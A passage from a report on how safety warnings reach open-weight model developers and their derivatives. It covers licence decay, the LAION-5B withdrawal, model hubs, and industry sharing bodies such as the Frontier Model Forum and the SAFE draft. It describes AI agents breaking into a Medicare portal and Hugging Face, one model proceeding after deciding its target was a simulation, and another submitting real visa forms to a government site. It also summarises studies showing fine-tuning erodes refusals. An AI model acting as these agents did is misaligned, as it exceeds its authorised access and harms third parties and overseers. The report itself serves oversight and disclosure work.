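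How much distrust matters depends on what the recipient is asked to do. If Anthropic advises other labs to check whether their test machines can reach the internet, Z.ai can do so in an afternoon without trusting Anthropic, which gains no customers from the check. If Anthropic advises a lab not to release its weights, it is asking a competitor to give up a product, and the lab will want strong evidence even if Anthropic is sincere. Warnings about dangerous capabilities are the most likely to lead to such requests, and they are central to the Forum's work. Companies are easier to believe when they report their own mistakes, as Anthropic did in July. That disclosure embarrassed Anthropic and gave it no obvious advantage over Z.ai or Moonshot. Both labs could use it to check their own tests, whatever they thought about distillation.

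## Why released weights are hard to warn about

Suppose Z.ai accepts a warning, confirms the flaw in GLM-5.3 and trains a corrected version. A company with a closed model could switch every customer to the corrected version on its own servers. Z.ai can do the same for people who use its hosted service, but for everyone else it can only post new files and hope they download them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that updates to open-weight models work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. Z.ai produced the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

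### From the developer to the people with copies

Z.ai doesn't know who has the old version, and a hub's download count doesn't identify them. Some developers "gate" their models, requiring people to apply before downloading, which presumably gives the developer a list of applicants. But the list would miss anyone who got the files from somebody else. Gating is also a nuisance for users, so a developer that wants its model to spread has a reason to avoid it. In the Hugging Face discussions that *When Models Meet Users* (2026) sorted by topic, access permission came up 85 times, compared with 61 for calling a model from code.

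Z.ai can't take the old version back either. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), no one can roll back every copy of a released model or ensure that every copy gets safety updates. Deleting the original page would stop new downloads from it, but it would also remove the most obvious place for existing users to find a warning.

Many copies of released weights aren't on Hugging Face. In August 2025 OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models there and through Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run the models on classified networks cut off from the internet, without any relationship with OpenAI. A notice on Hugging Face would reach such a network only if somebody carried it in.

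Derivatives also make released weights hard to warn about. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the derivatives of one of IBM's Granite 3.1 models on Hugging Face and found 146. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model. Five of those were fine-tuned and the rest were quantized, meaning compressed by storing each number less precisely. Only two of the eighteen had derivatives of their own, so the other 128 all descend from those two.

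If IBM corrected its model, none of the 146 derivatives would change. Each maker would have to start again from the corrected files. That is fairly easy for someone who only compressed the model, but fine-tuners need the data and settings they used the first time and have to test the result again. A student who adapted the model for a thesis and has since graduated probably won't redo the work.

### How far a notice travels

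IBM could still ask everyone who builds on its model to copy a safety notice onto their own page. Nobody seems to have measured how often people do this, but there is a good study of something similar. Some developers release weights under licences that forbid certain uses, such as surveillance or writing malware. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often these restrictions still appear on derivative models.

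Researchers collected the records of all 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025. They used tags, descriptions and model names to infer 1,033,781 links between a model and the one it came from. They then used a program to flag licences that restricted use. On a test set of 200 licences labelled by a human and a language model, 96% of the program's flags were correct, and it caught 91% of the restrictive licences. The main analysis examined how much readers could still tell about a model's restrictions. It covered 133,812 models descended, in up to ten steps, from 1,916 original models with restrictions.

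The restrictions disappeared quickly. On the fitted curve, the share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. That leaves about 59% of the original share after one step and about a fifth after three.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether someone reading the public record could work out if a restriction applied to a model. They could for 38% of models one step from the original. The figure was sometimes above half between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh, so the decline is less smooth than a half-life implies.

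Licence terms are lost mostly because people leave the licence out. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's licence differed from its parent's in only 15% of about 320,000 cases. Xu and colleagues found a much higher loss of 41% at each step, probably because their study counts a derivative with no stated licence as a loss. Some changes do look like breaches of the original terms. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, but when a Gemma derivative's licence changes, the new one is most often one of two standard licences without that requirement.

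Documentation also gets shorter as models are adapted. Models on Hugging Face usually have a model card, a page where the maker describes the model and its risks. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card is, on average, about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording that suggests software wrote them. Such software presumably fills in the base model's name and some training settings, and would copy a safety notice only if someone had programmed it to.

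Even researchers who document their work can leave out information about the weights they built on. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines a Central Kurdish speech model built on weights that can't be used commercially. The model's card omits the source of that restriction.

### Whether licences are a good guide to warnings

The 59% figure is probably too optimistic for safety notices, because licences have two advantages over warnings. A licence exists on the day of release, so someone who builds a derivative in March can copy it then. If the developer discovers a flaw in June, the derivative's maker has to hear about it and return to edit a page they may have forgotten. Licences are also legally binding, at least in principle.

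Other differences favour warnings. A fine-tuner may drop a restriction to make a derivative more popular, but has less reason to drop a warning. A warning is also compatible with any licence, whereas some licences conflict with limits on use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that Apache 2.0, the licence OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, does not allow such limits. If a derivative's card names its parent, a careful user can read the parent's page. News reports of a warning can also reach people without anyone copying it.

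The study is a snapshot of one hub, and the 59% is an average from a fitted curve. It is best used as a rough starting point for asking what happens when a warning has to pass through several people. If each maker passes a notice on with a fixed probability *p*, the chance that it reaches generation *n* is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

| Chance that each maker passes the notice on | 1 generation | 3 generations | 5 generations | 7 generations |
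|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 48% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 21% |
| 59% | 59% | 21% | 7% | 2% |

Even if nine in ten makers pass the notice on, fewer than half of seventh-generation models carry it. Most model families have fewer than seven generations, so the figures for the early generations matter more in practice.

The calculation also treats every model in a generation alike, though some matter much more for passing a notice on. In the IBM family, if the makers of the two fine-tuned models with descendants both ignored a notice, nobody further down would receive it through the chain. So a developer with little time should contact the makers of its most-copied derivatives first. Contacting every derivative's maker directly would work even better. If each message had an 80% chance of getting through, the notice would reach 80% of the seventh generation instead of 21%.

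Warnings can also be lost when somebody builds an application on a derivative. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from models on Hugging Face into applications on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Licences written for AI models, which often forbid harmful uses, survived only 4.2% of the time. An accountant using such an application would therefore be unlikely to see these terms, even if the model's card still included them.

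### When the warning no longer fits the model

Even a notice that gets past these obstacles may describe the wrong model, because fine-tuning can change how a model responds to harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this on a small chat version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released, and on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. Both models had already had safety training.

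They trained each model once through ordinary collections of requests and helpful answers, with no intention of making it less safe. Before and after, they gave it 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5. The percentages show how many answers got the worst grade:

| Training data | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after |
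|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general requests) | 0.3% | 16.1% | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly (general requests) | 0.6% | 12.1% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (requests about images) | 0% | 18.8% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Deliberate attacks did far more damage than accidental ones did. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses from 0.3% to 50% for Llama 2 and from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it cost less than 20 cents. But the accidental damage matters more for warnings, because most fine-tuners mean no harm and wouldn't think to check for it.

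Qi and colleagues also tried mixing examples of a model refusing harmful requests into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 250 examples, the rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, still well above the model's original 5.5%. Using 1,000 examples didn't lower it further (22.1%). Fine-tuning tended to weaken refusals most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so a derivative could still refuse some kinds of harmful request while answering others.

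These were 2023 models, and the grader was another model. Current models may hold up better, but good recent numbers on accidental weakening are hard to find, and Tse and colleagues, writing in 2026, still rely on Qi and colleagues for this point. Most of the later work they review is about deliberately removing safeguards. It shows that the larger the model, the more its dangerous abilities increase when its safeguards are removed. Innocent fine-tuning might also undo "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers reversed some of the best unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

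The most durable defence so far is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. According to the studies that Tse and colleagues cite, models trained this way resist harmful fine-tuning much better than models repaired after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, and a developer that has already released a model would have to train a new one to use this defence.

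Suppose Z.ai warns that GLM-5.3 answers harmful questions if they are phrased in the past tense, and it publishes a version that refuses them. A startup then fine-tunes the new version on tax questions. That training could undo part of the fix, and Z.ai's test results wouldn't show it. A useful warning to fine-tuners would therefore include the test, so that the startup could run it on its finished model. A test for the past-tense problem is easy to share, but a test about biological weapons is much harder to share because its questions may be dangerous.

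### Why developers hear so little back

Developers also need warnings from users. OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion by reviewing records of what its own models had done. If a researcher had been running an agent on downloaded GLM weights, Z.ai would have had no records to review and would have depended on the researcher, the agency or a journalist to report the intrusion.

According to Tse and colleagues, a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular case of misuse to its source. They cite *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, to support the point that nobody has a central view of downloaded models. NIST says that CAISI, the American testing centre, held three workshops with practitioners in 2025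 and reviewed the research literature for the report. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice also acknowledges that developers have difficulty monitoring open-weight models after release.

Developers have some indirect ways to learn about misuse of downloaded copies. Z.ai can watch for misuse on its hosted service and guess that people with downloaded copies are trying similar things. This probably misses the worst cases, since anyone planning serious harm has a reason to avoid a service that keeps logs. Z.ai can also test derivatives that people post publicly. Researchers are developing "fingerprints" hidden in a model's weights to show which base model a derivative came from. A fingerprint would help Z.ai identify a derivative after something went wrong, but Z.ai would have to learn about the problem some other way.

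This loss makes open-weight developers less useful to each other as sources of warnings, because they see few failures to report, however willing they are to share them. If Z.ai joined the Frontier Model Forum, it could contribute findings from its own tests and its hosted service, but it would know much less about how most people use its models than OpenAI knows about the use of its own.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

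The best-documented attempt to recall something like a released model involved a dataset, LAION-5B. The nonprofit LAION published it as a list of links to billions of captioned images, and developers used the links to collect training images. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the dataset was a source for leading image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney.

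An early warning reached the people responsible. In August 2022 someone reported an entry on Hugging Face whose description seemed to relate to paedophilia. Seven months later, in March 2023, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. The reply dealt with one entry out of billions. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, later noticed the exchange and found a suspicious entry himself, then tipped off David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory.

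Thiel published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that December. He compared the dataset's images with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), then used other software to look for abuse images not yet identified. He found more than 3,000 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). LAION told 404 Media that it was taking down LAION-5B and an older dataset, LAION-400M, until it could be sure they were safe.

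The takedown stopped new downloads from LAION, but it couldn't affect existing copies. Thiel warned that anyone who had downloaded the images, even as late as 2023, would have thousands of illegal ones. Some research groups may therefore have held illegal images without knowing it, and would have found out only from news coverage or a colleague.

A warning about images in a training dataset can't change models that have already learned from them. Fortune (2023) reported that newer versions of Stable Diffusion made harmful images much harder to create, but that an older version from 2022 was still built into other applications and tools even after the finding about the images became public. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it hadn't released that version, and no company accepted responsibility for it.

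On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned dataset made with Stanford and child-protection groups in Canada and the UK. LAION had removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. According to The Decoder, many of these links had probably stopped working already. People with an old copy could compare it with the new one and delete whatever LAION had removed.

Holders of LAION-5B could therefore fix their copies more easily than most people with downloaded weights, because they could remove 2,236 lines from a list without disturbing the other 5.5 billion. A model's knowledge of any one image is spread across its weights, so it can't be removed the same way. Holders also had an unusually strong reason to act, since possessing the images could be a crime, while a fine-tuner who ignores a notice about a new jailbreak usually faces no such consequence. Even so, two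 years passed between the report on Hugging Face and the cleaned release.

### What outsiders can find for themselves

Champandard and Thiel could search LAION-5B because LAION had published it. This is also an important argument for releasing weights, since people who can examine a model themselves don't have to wait for its developer to tell them about a flaw.

In their fine-tuning study, Qi and colleagues could adjust Llama 2's training in detail, first following Meta's instructions and then trying other settings. They found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened the model's safety more, which is practical advice for anyone fine-tuning a model. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they could change only the number of passes through the data, but they shared their results with OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI could then improve its fine-tuning service for every customer, while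 nobody could make such a change to the copies of Llama 2 already on people's machines.

Tse and colleagues describe several other benefits of releasing weights. Outsiders can check a developer's safety claims. Security testers can practise with the same tools as real attackers, and researchers can study what happens inside a model, which they usually can't do through a company's service. For a popular model such as GLM-5.3, outside testers may well find as much as a private warning would have contained.

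This works less well for the many little-known derivatives, because few researchers will examine a hobbyist's fourth version of a story-writing model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how hard it is to test thousands of models when new ones appear constantly, especially since checking how a model behaves after further fine-tuning takes a lot of computing power. When researchers do find a flaw, the developer still has to get the correction to everyone who needs it. Staged release, which gives selected testers access before the public, can at least reveal some flaws before there are copies to correct.

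### What model hubs can do

Hubs such as Hugging Face are the closest thing the open-weight world has to a central point of control, because they can remove models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a model fine-tuned to imitate the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Staff decided that people were using it for political purposes, which broke a condition attached to one of the components it was built from. Hugging Face first concealed the details of the removal request and revealed some of them only after press coverage, which shows why people might not want hubs to have much of this power. Removal is also a poor way to deliver warnings, since it does nothing for people who already have the model.

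A hub could do more by displaying a warning on every derivative. Makers often tag their models with the name of the base model, so Hugging Face already has a record of which model many derivatives were built from. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub automatically show the licence terms of whatever a model was built from. The same system could put IBM's notice on all the listed derivatives of Granite, without relying on each maker to copy it.

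Experience with ordinary software suggests that automatic records would help. A Python program lists the libraries it uses in a machine-readable form, so a scanner can check them for known flaws. Xu and colleagues compared Hugging Face with the Python registry PyPI by tracking how strict licences remained as projects built on other projects. On PyPI, average strictness, measured from 0 to 1, fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off, while on Hugging Face restrictions kept disappearing. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of licence restrict different things, and even on PyPI strictness fell by almost half at the first step.

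Xu and colleagues also simulated rules that a hub might impose. Without a new rule, at least 80% of models were impossible to judge by the seventh step. Requiring models to inherit their parents' licence terms hardly changed this when the hub enforced the rule for half of the models with missing information. The rule did badly largely because many families had no clear licence at the top to inherit. Requiring every model to state its terms delayed the 80% point to between eight and nine steps at the same level of enforcement, and to about 20 steps at 75% enforcement, though with a very wide range.

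A safety notice wouldn't have that problem, since it starts with a known model and a known developer. Its problem would be that some makers don't say which model they built on. Software can sometimes infer a model's parent from its weights, but Tse and colleagues accept that people can defeat this with some effort. The method could still help when a fine-tuner forgot to add the tag, since they wouldn't be trying to hide the parent.

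Hugging Face could also have its transformers library, which many developers use to run models, display a notice whenever someone loaded a model version with a known flaw. This would help a startup that downloaded GLM-5.3 in August and never looked at the model's page again, provided its machine was online and it kept the library up to date. It wouldn't help the operators of a classified network cut off from the internet, who might be using the model for the most sensitive work.

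## Attempts to carry warnings to outsiders

A model hub can display a warning only after someone has written it and agreed to release it. During 2026, several organisations tried to pass companies' findings on to a wider group of developers. The most ambitious plan, to circulate lessons from individual incidents, still seemed to be a draft at the end of the year.

### The Forum's briefs and its planned pilot

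The Frontier Model Forum already reaches outsiders through free issue briefs on its website, which they can read on the same day as an engineer at Google. The briefs give general advice on matters such as securing AI agents. Mistral could use one to design a safer test, but would not learn from it that another company's agent has just broken into a government portal. The briefs also appear slowly, averaging about one every two months since the Forum was founded.

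The Frontier Model Forum had a more promising idea for sharing specific findings. In its February 2026 progress update, it said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", but it gave no dates. xAI is the obvious first candidate. Z.ai also trains frontier models by the Forum's own definition, but export controls and the dispute over distillation would make it much harder to include. Hubs, startups and hobbyists would presumably come later, if at all.

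The pilot doesn't seem to have started. The Forum has apparently named no participants, and there seem to be no press reports of a trial. The Forum could be testing the idea privately with one company. But it publicised its members' sharing agreement in March 2025, and it would have even more reason to publicise an extension, which would answer the complaint that the channel is closed.

The Frontier Model Forum's May brief suggests one reason for the delay. The Forum describes information sharing as typically two-way and heavily dependent on trust, and warns that its value erodes quickly if participants fear exposure. Rivals take time to build that trust. A one-way mailing list would need much less of it, because a lab that only receives warnings reveals nothing about itself. Members could limit the list to findings that would do little harm if leaked. The Forum doesn't appear to have proposed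 such a list.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Companies mostly outside the Forum have formed their own body, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The founding partners included Cisco, IBM, Databricks, Hugging Face and Thinking Machines Lab, according to SiliconANGLE. The Linux Foundation now runs the Alliance. It had more than 120 members by 4 August and was still growing in the autumn, when the software company GitLab announced in *Building AI security in the open* (2026) that it was joining.

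The Open Secure AI Alliance has much looser entry rules than the Forum. On its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, it invites companies, researchers and government partners to contribute tools or research, work on shared standards or help shape advice for policymakers. It doesn't ask applicants to have trained a frontier model, so a ten-person startup that fine-tunes GLM could at least apply.

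So far the Alliance has mainly produced software. Nvidia's contributions include Garak, which scans language models for data leaks, prompt injection and ways around their safeguards. Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight model that classifies content for safety, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026), a Greek report on the group. SiliconANGLE lists four projects from Microsoft and a system from Uber that reconstructs the full chain of causes behind an agent's actions. Uber runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day.

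A scanner can be a good way to deliver a warning to a fine-tuner. A scan of the finished derivative might reveal that fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, which a notice about the original model wouldn't. But the scanner finds only the kinds of flaw that someone has already described and programmed it to look for, and the fine-tuner has to know that it exists. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, also asked how anyone would validate openly contributed tools, since volunteers do much of the work on such projects.

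### Incidents the draft exchange would cover

On 4 August, Alliance members published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, and asked for comments. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents, notify the organisations affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice based on them. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the same process would apply to open and closed systems. SAFE could also publish machine-readable tests and detection rules, which would suit the automatic notices that a hub might display.

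Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes three kinds of event that members would agree to report:

- An AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, events would be reportable regardless of intent, so a company would have to report an intrusion even if its agent had concluded that the target was a simulation. This rule would have covered the Claude model that reached that conclusion, as well as Gemini's intrusions, even though Gemini stopped by itself each time.

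Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that near misses may be the most useful part of the SAFE plan, because other developers rarely hear of them (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Infosecurity Magazine). An agent that tests a boundary and fails doesn't make the news, but its behaviour could alert anyone running a similar system.

SAFE would still miss many findings that outsiders need. If a company discovered that its new model could guide a novice through growing a pathogen, none of the three events would have happened, because no agent would have broken into anything. A jailbreak found in a laboratory test and Anthropic's study of learned cheating probably fall outside them too. The Forum's agreement covers capabilities and jailbreaks, so SAFE would fill a different gap from the one the Forum's pilot might fill.

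### What members would keep and send

After a reportable event, a member would have to preserve the prompts, a record of the agent's steps and tool use, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. Companies now publish very little of this. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which an agent caused harm its operator hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause and 12% gave the exact model and version. A developer reading such a disclosure often can't tell whether its own model is at risk. SAFE's analysts would have the details, but other developers would get only what the analysts chose to publish.

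Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compares the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out its actions, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The records it preserves could help open-weight developers in particular. Z.ai can't see what people do with downloaded copies of GLM-5.3, but a company that runs the model as an agent has its own harness and can keep the logs. If that company belonged to SAFE, its report could give Z.ai information it would otherwise never see. Coverage of the draft doesn't make clear whether SAFE would notify the model's developer as well as the victim of an intrusion. Notifying the developer would be valuable and take little extra effort.

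The deadlines are fairly strict. Cybersecurity Dive reports a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data, and Axios gives most of the others. Here they are applied to the Medicare intrusion, counting from 12 August, by which date OpenAI had documented it internally:

| What a member would have to do | Deadline | Date in the Medicare case | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
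| Tell the affected organisation | As soon as possible | From 12 August | OpenAI emailed on 10 September |
| Tell customers about exposed data | 72 hours | Probably not required | OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | 4 business days | 18 August | SAFE wasn't operating |
| Publish a preliminary report | 30 days | 11 September | The prime minister announced it on 24 September |
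| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | 10 November | Not known |

SAFE would therefore have heard about the intrusion more than five weeks before the public did. It could have used that time to tell other developers to search their agents' logs for similar behaviour. But the reported deadlines bind members, not SAFE, so a warning could still be delayed during the analysis. A reluctant company could also easily delay publication beyond the 30-day limit, because members would publish "when appropriate" and subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.

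Anthropic published its account about a week after it identified its incidents, well within the 30 days SAFE would allow. Google kept quiet for about seven weeks and would have missed that limit by about three weeks.

These deadlines can't help until someone notices the incident. Manifold found that a median of 70 days passed between an agent's first action and the company's disclosure. Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of Trulioo, told IT Brew that this was far too long. But the 70 days aren't directly comparable with SAFE's 30, because they include the time before anyone at the company knew about the incident. In the Medicare case, that period made up as many as eight of the fourteen weeks. Shortening it would require better monitoring.

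### Why a company might not report

Suppose a startup's agent probes a hospital's server but fails to get in, and the hospital doesn't notice. Reporting the incident would teach other developers something useful, but the startup would gain very little and create a record that could hurt it later. The draft offers no safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that report voluntarily. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a critical commentary, quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and points out that someone suing the company could demand the logs it had preserved for SAFE.

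The people behind SAFE cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as their model, but that system gives pilots much better reasons to report than SAFE's draft offers. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026) compares the two. Pilots report to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can penalise them. NASA removes identifying details, and the administration waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. The system has received more than a million reports without exposing anyone who filed one. SAFE's draft also lists removing identifying details as a principle, but reports would go to the Alliance itself, whose members include the reporter's competitors. TinyFish is a minor source, though Axios also notes that SAFE lacks a safe harbour.

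The aviation rules exclude accidents, crimes and deliberate violations from protection. If SAFE copied them exactly, OpenAI might not be protected for the attack on Hugging Face, which did real damage, but the startup in the example probably would be. That distinction seems sensible because the public tends to hear about serious incidents eventually, and the victims may deserve compensation. Near misses are easier to hide, so reporting them needs more encouragement. The Alliance would need lawmakers' help to grant immunity from regulators or lawsuits.

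Nvidia is more optimistic. Julien Soriano, one of its security executives, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Security teams do regularly swap information about attackers, but they are usually describing attacks by other people, whereas SAFE would ask companies to describe harm done by their own agents. The existing sharing is therefore only modest evidence that companies would be willing to disclose such harm.

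No published account shows that SAFE has handled a report. In early September the Alliance's site still presented SAFE as a request for comments, and no revised or final text seems to have been announced since. Members may nonetheless have started exchanging reports informally.

### Who belongs to which body

The memberships of the Forum and the Alliance barely overlap. Tech.eu reported in October that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were absent from the Alliance. This table combines the most recent information about several well-known companies, and includes Akrites, a project for repairing flaws in open-source software:

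| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Open Secure AI Alliance | Founding member of Akrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No |

This is a serious problem for SAFE because the four Forum members outside the Alliance are the companies whose models were involved in the incidents during Irregular's tests. If SAFE had been running in the spring, none of them would have had to report anything to it. Mistral and Hugging Face could have exchanged reports with Nvidia, but the four companies with the most to report would not have taken part.

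Amazon and Microsoft could partly connect the two groups by reporting their own agents' incidents to SAFE while continuing to use the Forum's channel. The Forum's terms probably wouldn't let them pass on what other members tell them. A formal arrangement between the groups would work better. The Forum wrote in February that it wanted its practices to fit with other sharing channels as they emerged, including those for incident reports, but there is no public sign of an agreement with SAFE.

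It isn't known whether the absent companies refused to join, never applied or were waiting for approval. At a conference in Prague, Mark Weatherford, who heads cybersecurity policy at Nvidia, was asked about OpenAI's absence from the Alliance. He replied that a number of big companies hadn't signed up and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting a queue of "hundreds and hundreds" of applicants. His answer doesn't establish that OpenAI was in the queue. With that many applicants, a small company could wait some time for a place, even though the Alliance's stated requirements are easy to meet.

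Vetting could also keep out the developers most cut off from other channels. Weatherford said there were some companies and organisations "that you may not want to be part of this", and he seems to have mentioned countries too. Coverage of the Alliance names no Chinese lab among its members, although Hugging Face relied on Z.ai's model to investigate the attack that led to the Alliance's creation. If Z.ai can't join, it can still use the Alliance's open tools and read any advice SAFE publishes, but it would miss any confidential exchange.

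The Alliance's neutrality is also in some doubt. Nvidia, which sells the chips people use to run open-weight models, launched the Alliance, helped draft SAFE and supplies several of the shared tools. Weatherford said Nvidia was trying to "get in front of" the debate in Washington over new AI laws. The Alliance argues on its site that open models and open weights are essential to secure AI. An executive at Anthropic could reasonably worry that a confidential report about a failure of Claude would become an argument against closed models. Z.ai has a similar worry about anything it tells the Forum.

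To address this, the draft recommends independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls SAFE's findings. The Linux Foundation is also a more neutral host than Nvidia would be, although it has publicly campaigned for open weights. Not all the absent companies oppose the Alliance's aims. Tech.eu, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI and Google signed the open letter that led to its creation. Giving closed labs seats on a governing board would probably reassure them more than another promise of neutrality.

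### Why software flaws are easier to share

Open and closed developers already cooperate on fixing flaws in ordinary software. On 25 June 2026, a month before the Alliance's launch, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, which gives open-source maintainers a shared response team and one confidential process for receiving reports, preparing fixes and disclosing flaws. AI models can now find flaws in a major open-source project within minutes, and maintainers risk being overwhelmed by reports. Companies take part by contributing engineers or money. If an important project has no active maintainer, Akrites will maintain it.

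Developers don't have to join Akrites to get the fixes it helps produce. If Google found a flaw in PyTorch, a free library that many AI developers use to train models, Akrites could work with PyTorch's maintainers on a fix. Mistral, Z.ai and the student fine-tuner could then get the fix by installing the next version. They wouldn't need to know that Google had found the flaw, and Google wouldn't need to trust them.

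Several features of software make this possible. All the members use the flawed component and none of them competes on it, so repairing it gives nobody an advantage. The maintainers are easy to identify, and they can usually reproduce the flaw from a description, fix it and publish an identifier that lets scanners find old copies. The details also need to stay secret only for a limited time, because they do much less harm once a fix is available and most users have installed it.

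A finding about a model often lacks these features. Krell observes that when an agent uses access it shouldn't have, there is "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". The same agent may behave properly on the next attempt. A report about the behavior can reveal how a competitor trains its models, and there may be nobody responsible for the problem across the industry. If a jailbreak works on downloaded weights, there may never be a safe time to publish it. Jack Nelson, the security chief at Ivanti, told IT Brew that the system for cataloguing software flaws was a decent though imperfect guide for disclosures about agents.

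Some AI findings are much more like software flaws than others. A badly configured test machine and a library that handles model files unsafely each have a clear fault and a clear remedy, whichever model is involved. Akrites or something like it could, with few changes, carry such findings to open-weight developers. A model's tendency to break into websites when a task is hard needs a different kind of report, with enough detail for others to run their own tests.

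Even for software, a warning does not guarantee a fix. Varun Badhwar, who runs the security company Endor Labs, said at the launch that fewer than 5% of the thousands of validated open-source flaws found in recent months had been patched. His company sells help with this problem, so the figure deserves some caution. JPMorganChase, another founding member, wants to judge the project by how many systems install a fix rather than by how many fixes it publishes. Akrites doesn't seem to have published either count by December.

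### Open meetings and public guidance

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is probably the easiest of these groups for an individual to join. Technical participation is free and open to all developers, and sponsoring organisations pay the costs. People from Google, Cisco, IBM and Anthropic chair its two main committees. A hobbyist can therefore join technical work that two Forum members help to lead, without applying to the Forum or waiting in the Alliance's queue.

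CoSAI's participants work on securing the AI supply chain, preparing defenders for new threats, managing risk, and designing secure agents. The supply-chain group covers the risks of using someone else's model and ways of tracing a model's origin, which matter a great deal to fine-tuners. Its members develop guidance in public repositories, so others can read and correct it.

CoSAI doesn't offer a private channel for findings about a particular model. A new weakness in GLM-5.3 would reach CoSAI's guidance only after somebody had published the weakness or turned it into a general lesson. Guidance also takes much longer to write than an alert, but it would help a startup design an agent with limited permissions, which would reduce the damage from a flaw that nobody had warned the startup about.

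### Reports that go to governments

In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting breaches and other incidents to federal officials. The next day three American agencies, including the standards agency NIST, published voluntary advice on handling incidents during training.

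An incident Anthropic disclosed that month shows why other developers might want to see such reports. A Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. Anthropic counted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, none of which the department processed, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Any company testing agents on web forms could make the same mistake. If Anthropic had told only the government, those companies would have depended on officials to pass on the warning.

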